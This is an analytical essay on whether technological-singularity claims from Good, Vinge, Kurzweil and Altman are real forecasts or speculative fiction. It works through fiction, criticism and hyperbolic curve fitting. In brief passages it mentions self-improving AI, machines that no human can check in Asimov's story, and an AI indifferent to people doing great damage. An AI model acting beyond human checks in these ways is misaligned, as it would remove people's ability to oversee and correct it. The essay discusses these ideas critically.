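# Singularity forecasts: serious prediction or speculative fiction?

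## What the singularity claim says and what would make it a forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or a merger of people and machines, surpasses ordinary human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Most versions rely on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster or larger. The loop would lead to superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea developed in scattered essays between the 1950s and the 1990s and reached a wide public through the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books. It now comes up in interviews with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

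Some people treat the singularity claim as a prediction with dates and a mechanism. Others call it speculative fiction, and often add that it hides the labour, money, energy and political choices on which technology depends. This section starts with the original wordings because later writers have changed them.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article about the mathematician, who was a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

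Ulam wrote one sentence about it. He gave no date for the conversation, no year for the singularity and no cause beyond technology in general, and he did not mention thinking machines. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, but Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, treated them as von Neumann's own and read into them the idea that progress is exponential. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, went further and wrote that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, though nothing in the memoir supports that verb. Ulam did discuss von Neumann's actual forecasts on the next page. He wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that his fear of another calamity soon after it proved wrong.

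In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and one with the baby Newton's for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, which Good defined in a note as far faster than any science ever had. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought the main hope would lie with specially bred men and women.

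Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave a probability instead of a single year. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

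The early steps of this argument hold by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at machine design. The explosion needs an extra premise, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to continue. The argument also does not show that anyone will build the first machine. The estimate about the twentieth century was a separate judgement, so the argument can still be valid even though the estimate was wrong.

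Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's explosion. On his university web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine his first attempt at the subject in print. People usually cite the paper he wrote for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it, he noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He listed four ways such intelligence could arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up", people could become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists could improve the human brain.

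Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He had read a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so he gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The "event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

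Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the complex design work that further gains required, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge. But a few lines later he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought competition would defeat any ban, even if every government feared the outcome.

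The best-known date for the singularity is 2045, which Kurzweil gave on the website for his 2005 book. He predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The book describes the singularity as a "future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The prediction rests on exponential growth in information technology, which Kurzweil attributes to a "law of accelerating returns". Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate and never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil accepted that growth rates would stay finite and that history would only appear to rupture, at least to people without enhancements.

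The research group AI Impacts reconstructed Kurzweil's arithmetic in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends $10¹² a year on computation, a billion times as much, so it adds 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is also Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second, and the same annual spending adds 10³⁵, a billion times his estimate for all human brains.

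AI Impacts asked why Kurzweil chose a billion. If machines add the equivalent of all human thought every year from the early 2030s, that already sounds disruptive, but Kurzweil sets a later date because he thinks the expansion would not yet be profound enough. The 2045 date therefore combines a projection of when hardware will reach a certain level with a judgement that this level is the one that transforms human life. AI Impacts also pointed out that the calculation compares a year's production of computers with the existing stock of brains, though this probably matters less because computers last only a few years.

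Kurzweil has since kept the date, around 2045, but changed the description. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) describes the singularity as an "event" in which people merge with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and extend their minds millions of times over. Kurzweil now stresses that the word is a metaphor.

His other date, 2029, is more concrete. He expects that by then a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to tell which is which. Alan Turing did not specify how to run the test, so Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor set their own, harder rules for a bet on it. On the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil made a much larger claim when he gave the same year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do".

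### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

By 2009, Amnon Eden and his colleagues had found it unclear which claim critics of the singularity were attacking. Accounts differed on the singularity's cause, its timescale, and whether it was an event or a period. But Eden concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, but authors differ on which quantity. Good wrote about intelligence and Kurzweil about computations per dollar, while others have used economic output or the pace of milestones in evolution. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Cheaper computation, for example, does not by itself show that intelligence or the economy is growing.

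Discontinuity means a turning point in history. Eden traced the metaphor to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. The metaphor can refer to a break in the process itself or a break in anyone's ability to predict it. Kurzweil denies a mathematical break but accepts that unenhanced people would struggle to follow what happens. If the break in prediction is strict, a forecaster could still forecast the singularity's arrival but not life after it.

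Eden described superintelligent minds as so far beyond ours that IQ tests cannot meaningfully measure them. This makes the claim hard to check, because the usual test of intelligence would not work on such minds. Eden listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

The three-part formula is more useful as a checklist than as a definition. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity. So a person can accept one part of the claim on good evidence and still reject the rest.

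Eden also separated two versions of the singularity and blamed their shared name for endless confusion. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and most accounts of this are hopeful, with an end to disease, ageing and hunger. The older texts do mix the two versions. Good treated human breeding as a fallback, Vinge thought that enhancing people was probably the easier route to superintelligence, and Kurzweil expects human-level machines first and a merger afterwards.

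Allowing several routes to the singularity gives a forecaster more ways to be right, and Vinge cited the number of routes as a reason for confidence. It also makes it harder to tell whether the event has happened. In the same essay, he remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If the threshold were a test score, and people with computers counted, the event would have happened by 1993, twelve years before the start of the period he forecast.

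### Forecast, scenario, prophecy and fiction

A forecast is a claim about the future with a defined event, a date or probability, and a way to tell whether it was right. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its author may or may not present as likely. Prophecy, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, is an unconditional claim that history must take a certain course. Speculative fiction consists of stories about the consequences of an imagined change, without claiming that the change will happen.

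One text can contain several of these. Good forecast a self-redesigning machine for 1978, and on the same page sketched a scenario in which an American machine and a Russian one meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 has the shape of a forecast. His statement that the singularity will happen if it can is close to prophecy: technical possibility is the only condition left in it, and no law or political decision could make a difference. (He softened this later in the essay, where he said that people were still free to set the initial conditions.)

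By definition, a forecast must meet three tests. The event must be clear enough that even opponents would agree on whether it had happened. The forecast must give a date or a probability, and preferably both, because a claim that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong. It must also have a scoring method, such as a measurement, a panel of judges or a bet with written rules. Here is how the main claims do on these tests.

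| Claim | Defined event? | Date or probability? | Way to score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, in Ulam's paraphrase | No | Neither | No |
| Good, 1962: a machine redesigns itself and science explodes | Partly | 1978, as a guess | Yes; it missed |
| Good, 1965: a machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Yes, though it sets no test | More probable than not, by the end of 2000 | Yes; it did not happen |
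| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes | Partly | 2005 to 2030, with no stated probability | Only in clear cases |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | Yes, under the rules of the bet | By 2029 | Yes |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | No; only the hardware level has a number | Around 2045 | For the hardware only |

Good's 1978 guess was a forecast of sorts, but it was wrong, so a claim can pass the tests and still be incorrect. His 1965 estimate is harder to judge, because a person who says "more probable than not" expects to be wrong fairly often. One miss is evidence against such an estimate but doesn't refute it, and the evidence is stronger if Good privately meant 95 per cent than if he meant 55. A claim that fails the tests could also turn out to be true. Something that deserved the name "singularity" could arrive in 2045, but under Kurzweil's definitions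 people would still argue about whether it had.

The table is also evidence against a single verdict on the whole literature. Claims about machines that match or beat people are fairly close to being forecasts, but most claims about the singularity proper, where human life changes beyond recognition, are not. The singularity claims tend to combine the date of a machine with the description of an epoch, which makes the epoch look more precise than it is.

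### Altman's three statements

Sam Altman is a harder case because his statements are about the present. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explains the term as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Then, on a podcast from the investment firm a16z released on 6 December 2026, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek).

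The statements from July and December cannot both be true of one event, because a singularity that had begun by July could not still be about to begin in December. Either Altman changed his mind or the meaning of the word changed.

The 2025 statement is easier to fit in if the metaphor is taken literally. A traveller who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so humanity could already have crossed the first and be close to the second. But Altman's essay doesn't use the metaphor that way. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. An event horizon is supposed to make such predictions impossible. In Eden's terms, Altman kept acceleration and superintelligence but dropped discontinuity.

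A threshold for when the singularity begins would settle much of this. If it begins when AI first gives substantial help with AI research, the July statement was right and the December one was wrong. Altman's 2025 essay described something similar as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. If the singularity begins only when AI improves itself with no human help, the July statement was premature and the December one may be right. In December Sanders quoted Altman describing full recursive self-improvement as a button that people might push, and saying he was not very confident that pushing it would go well. Altman has not said which threshold he means, and Sanders noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

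A version of the claim that could fail is not hard to write, though it would be unfair to expect one in a podcast conversation. One example would be a 70 per cent probability that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will design and train a successor that beats it on a named set of tests, with no person working on the design. Altman's own essay goes some way towards this. He wrote that systems that can work out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. The claim about insights has a year, a rough probability and a kind of event that specialists could judge. The claim about robots is weaker, since "may" excludes nothing and factory robots were doing real tasks long before 2025.

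Two disputes remain open after this sorting. One is whether the singularity claim is a forecast at all. The answer depends on which part of the claim a person asserts, whether evidence supports the mechanism, and how accurate the parts that can be dated have proved.

Another question is whether the claim hides the conditions on which technology develops. Von Neumann considered them in his 1955 essay for Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which described a crisis that arose because the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. Kurzweil's date also depends on such a condition, since he assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. He treats this as one input to his calculation, but critics of the singularity think it deserves most of the attention, because somebody has to raise the money, build the chips and power stations, and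 get permission to do it.

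## Evidence from texts: the exchange between science fiction and technical writing

Critics who call the singularity speculative fiction have some historical support. Novelists and engineers have exchanged the idea for about 150 years, and Vinge, who did as much as anyone to establish it, worked in both fields. The texts are good evidence of where the idea came from and what writers have used it for, but much weaker evidence of whether the singularity will happen. Critics often treat these as one question.

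### How the idea moved between stories and essays

In *Erewhon* (1872), the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines that evolve by a kind of natural selection, and a society that gives up advanced technology for fear of being overtaken by machines. Alan Turing mentioned the novel in 1951 while discussing machines more intelligent than people, as Stephens (2015) notes in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English at the University of Arkansas.

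Machines that design their own successors, unlike Butler's, appeared in magazine stories before Good wrote about them. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on Kurzweil and his forerunners, gives two examples: John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In Asimov's story, mathematicians spend years calculating an artificial brain, use it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeat the process. After ten rounds, they have Machines that run the world economy and that no human can check. Good first wrote about a superhuman machine that could do its own programming a year later, in a book review.

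Asimov published the idea first, which does not prove that Good took it from him, but the two men knew some of the same people. Good's 1962 essay on self-designing machines appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited and to which Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke contributed. Good later advised the director Stanley Kubrick on the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Kubrick wrote with Clarke. The film's computer, HAL, never redesigns itself, so Good's best-known idea does not appear in it.

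Vinge wrote about the singularity in an opinion piece before he put it in a novel. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a handful of people wake from suspended animation after some fifty million years and find no other humans on Earth. They consider ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens as explanations. One character argues that progress accelerated until people became something the sleepers could not understand. Vinge never shows this happening. His characters slept through it, and one of them says that only a witness could know what it was.

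In the novel, people can raise human intelligence by 2200 and disappear some time afterwards, whereas Vinge's 1993 essay forecasts superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. If the essay's forecast came true, nobody would call the novel's date a failed prediction. But Vinge did make a prediction in the book's nonfiction afterword, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote of "objective evidence that we're falling into a technological singularity" and told his readers that they would live through it.

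The novel *Marooned in Realtime* also helped bring the idea of the singularity to people who read about real technology. A guest editor at the magazine *Whole Earth Review* had first read about the idea in the novel, felt haunted by it, and invited Vinge to write about his current views. The editor then introduced *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine's version of the NASA paper.

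In that version of the essay, Vinge complained that the prospect of the singularity made it harder to write science fiction, his other profession. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to known science, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans, so a realistic story about the far future could no longer have people like us at its centre.

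Vinge got around the wall by changing the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its companions, the level of intelligence possible depends on the region of the galaxy, and Earth lies in a zone where true AI is impossible. Stephens calls this an admission of defeat for a hard science-fiction writer. In a later note on the essay, Vinge admitted that the whole field had a "bag of tricks" for denying superhuman machines or keeping them away from the plot. The SF Encyclopedia lists some, such as stopping before the takeoff or giving a posthuman world one untypical character whom today's readers can like. These tricks solve a problem that novelists have and forecasters don't, which is that readers need someone to follow, whether or not such people would matter in the future described.

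### Stross's novel and Stross's essay

The British novelist Charles Stross depicted life during and after a gradual singularity in *Accelerando*, which began as magazine stories in 2001 and became a novel in 2005. It follows several generations of one family, starting with Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas and fights for the legal rights of lobsters whose minds run as software. By the end, ordinary people live in plenty, but far from Earth. The AI systems that grew out of their technology have dismantled the inner planets to make computing material, and trade with each other in an "Economics 2.0" in which humans cannot compete. The family finds the remains of similar civilisations elsewhere, which stagnated because they ran short of bandwidth.

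Some readers of *Accelerando* assumed that Stross believed in the singularity. In June 2011 he published *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." It argues against superintelligent AI, the copying of human minds into computers, and the idea that we already live in a simulation, though Stross admitted that he could not prove any of them impossible. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought the essay to a wider audience.

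Stross argued that superintelligent AI was unlikely because it would first require human-equivalent AI, which he also thought unlikely. Human intelligence evolved because it helped a primate survive, he reasoned, and much of what comes with it, such as laziness, moods and a need for sleep, is no use to someone who has paid for a machine to do work. He also expected ethical problems, since switching off a conscious program might count as murder, and governments might restrict the research as they restrict research on embryos. He predicted attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and he did not expect a takeoff, fast or slow.

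In his novel *Rule 34*, Charles Stross used an AI design that he credited to another novelist, Karl Schroeder. Such an AI would attach its sense of self to the person it served, so it would treat that person's needs as its own and have no rival interests.

Stross added a link to the economist Robin Hanson, who had published his own doubts about self-improving AI the same day. Hanson, a reader of Stross's novels, wrote in *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he was honoured. Stross's point about what buyers want is an economic argument, so evidence could support or undermine it. But it works best against machines that copy the human mind, including its drives. Good's loop requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do, and a very capable servant could do that job. One commenter on the essay made nearly this objection, saying that Stross had dealt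 with AI modelled on humans and had left open the general question of whether AI could improve itself. Another thought that people would build self-aware machines whatever the consequences, and said he would do it himself if he could. Altman's description of full recursive self-improvement as a button that people might push suggests that some buyers may want more than a servant.

### Whether the essays are themselves science fiction

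The best-known academic definition of science fiction comes from the literary scholar Darko Suvin, who called it the literature of cognitive estrangement in *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* (1979). A story estranges when it makes the reader's own world look odd by setting a different one beside it. The estrangement is cognitive when the difference has a rational explanation, unlike the magic in a fairy tale. Suvin called the new thing that makes the difference, such as a time machine or a thinking computer, the "novum".

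*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical overview of AI speculation, quotes a later account of the novum by Isabella Hermann. In her account, the novum has to make sense within the world of the story but does not have to be possible in reality.

Vinge's essay passes much of Suvin's test. Superhuman intelligence is a novum, the trend in hardware supplies a rational explanation, and the comparison between our future position and that of animals is estranging. But the essay fails on Hermann's clarification. If superhuman intelligence turns out to be impossible, the essay will be wrong, while *Marooned in Realtime* will be as good a novel as before. Vinge accepted the risk of being wrong when he described what people would see if no singularity came. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* fails for the same reason, since its figures for computations per dollar are useless unless they are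 true of this world.

In a 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that science fiction describes and does not predict, and left prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. She distinguished them by purpose, so by her standard Kurzweil is a futurologist, as is Vinge in his essays, regardless of the quality of their work.

Stephens thinks the essays belong with fiction. He points out that Vinge and Kurzweil treat the singularity as certain while insisting that nobody can comprehend it, which he regards as a paradox. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since an engineer can predict that a dam will burst without being able to say where each house will end up. Vinge seems to have drawn a similar line. He was willing to forecast the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but in his notes for a 2005 lecture to computing professionals,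 *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he wrote that speculation about life after the singularity "naturally goes beyond futurology into fantasy".

### The singularity as a picture of the present

Many critics care more about what the idea of the singularity reveals about the people who hold it than about whether the singularity will happen. The novelist Cory Doctorow takes this approach to science fiction. In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), he called it a literature of the present and wrote that Orwell had turned 1948 into *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *radical presentism in tin house* (2009), he added that Mary Shelley used *Frankenstein* to write about her contemporaries' fear that technology would overpower its makers, not because she was worried about reanimated corpses.

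Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) applies the same reading to Kurzweil, arguing that anyone who asks whether his singularity is accurate misunderstands "the nature of prophecy" (in a looser sense than Popper's). This reading suits Orwell, who was not offering a forecast, better than it suits Kurzweil. Kurzweil has invited the question of accuracy by giving dates, betting on one of them and grading his own past predictions.

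When Cory Doctorow interviewed Ray Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, in "When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device", he wrote that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. He treats its use in novels as separate from both. That distinction mattered in his response to Annalee Newitz, who argued on the website io9 in 2010 that the singularity was not going to happen.

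Newitz complained that the predicted future is not weird enough. In passages Doctorow quoted on Boing Boing, Newitz compared believers in the singularity to early reformers who expected industry to solve every social problem. Friedrich Engels then walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century and found lives ruined by pollution and by cities built around factories. Newitz concluded that new technologies fix some things and cause problems that nobody anticipated.

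Doctorow agreed about the predictions but defended the novels. He argued that in books such as Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular*, the singularity is a straw man that writers set up to attack the belief that technology cures everything. I think a reader can grant that both of them were right about utopias. But the history is odd support for the title of Newitz's essay, *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, because industrialisation had terrible side effects and happened anyway. The example counts against Kurzweil's happy ending but not against Good's loop, and it barely counts against Vinge, who listed human extinction among the possible results.

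The most ambitious reading treats the singularity as an image of finance capital, meaning wealth that grows through trade in financial claims instead of goods. The critic Steven Shaviro proposed this reading in his 2009 essay *The Singularity Is Here*, and Stephens develops it with the example of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Computers trade derivatives faster than a person can follow, and the market seems to run by itself, although people wrote the contracts and other people bear the losses. Stephens argues that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns hides the role of people in the same way, by making technology appear to advance without any social or political cause.

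Stephens's best evidence is that *The Singularity Is Near* promises a rupture in human history and an end to scarcity, yet keeps intellectual property and business models. He overstates the point when he writes that Kurzweil does not spare a page for society or government, since he then cites Kurzweil's passages on warfare and the protection of information rights. Still, Kurzweil does take present arrangements for granted, which supports the charge that the singularity claim hides the conditions on which technology depends.

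Some fiction does better by depicting an economy that continues after machines make goods abundant. In Tom Purdom's story "Bank Run", which Stephens discusses at length and dislikes for its free-market politics, machines can make almost any object on demand. Prices and wages fall by about seventy per cent, and two decades of disruption follow. Then the bankers return, because the machines still need energy, raw materials and people who can design new products. Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* starts from a similar abundance and replaces money with a currency based on reputation. The two stories can't settle which kind of economy would follow.

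The finance reading can't explain where the singularity idea came from, because Campbell published his story in 1932 and Good his essay in 1962, well before computers traded derivatives. Finance may help to explain why the idea appealed to readers in the 2000s, and it fits *Accelerando* closely. The method also allows very different readings of the same idea. Stephens reads the singularity as a capitalist fantasy and also as Marx's revolution with a different ending, and accepts that the metaphor allows both. By the end he says that the singularity is "already here" in financial contracts that only computers could devise, which may be true of finance but has nothing to do with superintelligence.

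### From "it came from fiction" to "it is fiction"

Few critics write the argument from fictional origin out in full. A fair version would be:

1. The singularity came out of science fiction.
2. Science-fiction writers make things up to entertain people and are not trying to predict.
3. An idea that someone made up to entertain people is still just a story when it turns up in an essay or a company's plans.
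4. So the singularity is a story, and nobody should treat it as a forecast.

The first premise, that the idea of the singularity came out of science fiction, is about half true. Campbell and Asimov published stories about machines that design their own successors before Good wrote about them. But the word "singularity" comes from Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, the standard argument comes from Good, who was a statistician, and Vinge's opinion piece came out three years before his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. An accurate premise would be that the idea came out of a long exchange between fiction and technical writing, though this makes a weaker start to the argument.

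The second premise has good support from inside the profession. In a later essay for Scientific American, about technology billionaires who try to build what they read about in their teens, Stross wrote that authors like him are trying to earn a living and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". They recycle earlier authors' work, much as a language model does when trained on the output of other language models. Grba likewise writes that AI in science fiction can supply metaphors and thought experiments but no "valid foresights", because it is drama for a popular audience. People can still score whether some writers have predicted well. Vinge's afterword is an important exception to the premise, because he was the writer who mattered most here.

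The argument fails at the third premise. An idea's origin explains why somebody thought of it but doesn't determine whether it is true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it the year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard's idea was right because of how neutrons behave. A less successful borrowing is the "metaverse", a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, on which Stross mentions that Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion. Whether that money was well spent depends on the product and its customers, not on the novel.

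Origin does matter in one way. If someone finds the singularity plausible mainly because films and novels have made it familiar, that feeling is not evidence and they should discount it. Grba similarly warns that science fiction can "sweeten" certain concepts for engineers regardless of their merit, and so crowd out alternatives. This is a reason to ask for other evidence, but not to expect that evidence to be bad. Grba's complaints about the genre's turgid prose and his doubts about the maturity of the engineers who enjoy it have no bearing on what computers will do.

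Eden, a defender of the singularity, argued that critics often attack film plots instead of the hypotheses that researchers have published. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent AI sends robots to gun people down, and in *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Nearly all the serious authors he surveyed reject such plots. They worry that an AI indifferent to people could do great damage in pursuit of some goal. Eden accused some journalists of attributing film plots to authors who had explicitly rejected them.

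This is a fair answer to a newspaper article illustrated with a killer robot, but it does not answer the better critics. Newitz objected to a vision of history, Stephens quoted Kurzweil's book at length, and Grba discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eden also acknowledged that philosophers and scientists had used films to explain the singularity, so the confusion was not entirely the critics' fault.

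His reply doesn't answer a stronger criticism, that serious authors may drop the killer robots but still structure their accounts like thrillers. A thriller works well with one firm or laboratory at the centre, one moment when everything changes, and an ending in either paradise or extinction. Much writing about the singularity has some of these features. Vinge imagined researchers who are "just tweaking some parameters" when the machine wakes up. The accounts Eden surveyed tend towards disaster or paradise, with little in between. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has a single leading company and two endings.

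The usual evidence for the singularity does not support a story of this shape. A curve of rising computer performance does not show whether one firm or twenty will lead, or whether historians will be able to name the day it happened. Each of these features needs its own evidence, and each lowers the probability of the whole story. For example, a forecaster might give a 60 per cent chance that AI will greatly speed up AI research, a 50 per cent chance that, if it does, one firm will pull far ahead, and a 50 per cent chance that, if both happen, there will be a single recognisable turning point. The full story would then have a probability of only 15 per cent, even though each step seemed plausible.

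This doesn't show that the shape is wrong. There could be good economic reasons for one firm to pull ahead, for example, and the resemblance to a thriller would then be a coincidence. *Accelerando* also shows that a novelist can do without this shape, since Stross's singularity is gradual, has no hero firm and leaves people both richer and worse placed. The charge is that forecasters who include these features bear the burden of proof, and should be able to support them with reasons other than that they make a good story.

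The novelist Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, recommended working with sets of scenarios, usually four, to guard against the "default future" that everybody assumes is coming. Vinge had presented four scenarios in his 2005 lecture, where he warned his audience not to "buy a single grand projection". In the first, civilisation loses its computers because it has come to depend on one kind of vulnerable chip. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their lives maintaining old software, which is roughly the background of his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. The third is the singularity, which he still considered the most likely future, barring disaster. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere.

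Vinge based the first three on different futures for Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Exponential growth could collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce superhuman intelligence. He had written or recommended fiction for each, so the choice between them had to depend on evidence about the trend.

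## Evidence from long-run trends: fitting curves to history

Singularity forecasters often take a quantity such as world population, economic output or computations per dollar, fit an equation to its past values, and extend the curve into the future. The result depends heavily on which equation they choose, because some equations reach infinity on a particular date and others never do.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

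A quantity x grows exponentially when dx/dt = kx, where k is its constant percentage growth rate. Its size at time t is x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is its starting size, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises in proportion to size, so that a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The equation is then dx/dt = kx², and its solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), so x becomes infinite at that time.

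For example, suppose x starts at 1, growing at 1 per cent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It reaches 2 after 50 years and is then growing at 2 per cent a year, so the next doubling takes 25 years, the one after that 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so x doubles infinitely many times within a century. With exponential growth at a constant 1 per cent, x would reach only about 2.7 in that time.

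A literal singularity therefore needs doubling times that shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, pointing out that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1. He did not expect growth rates to rise for ever either, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they reached 10 or 100 per cent a year.

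Most of Kurzweil's charts of computing power show exponential growth, and in some the growth rate itself rises exponentially. None show hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a finite date. In his mathematical model, better computers add to knowledge and knowledge improves computers, which produces exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, which is extremely fast but still finite at every date.

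### The population equation of 1960

The best-known hyperbolic forecast reached its target date on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, had published it in *Science* in November 1960. They suggested that a human population's growth rate might rise with its size, because people communicate and a larger population can therefore cooperate more effectively against nature. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food.

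They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, and the typical error was about 7 per cent. The formula reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

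Here is how the formula compares with the actual population. The last column gives the annual growth rate that the formula requires.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For more than thirty years, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's record of the debate lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. According to a *Science* news report of October 2026, the public health expert Harold Dorn, an early critic, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved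 unreliable. The forecast did fail, but much later than he expected.

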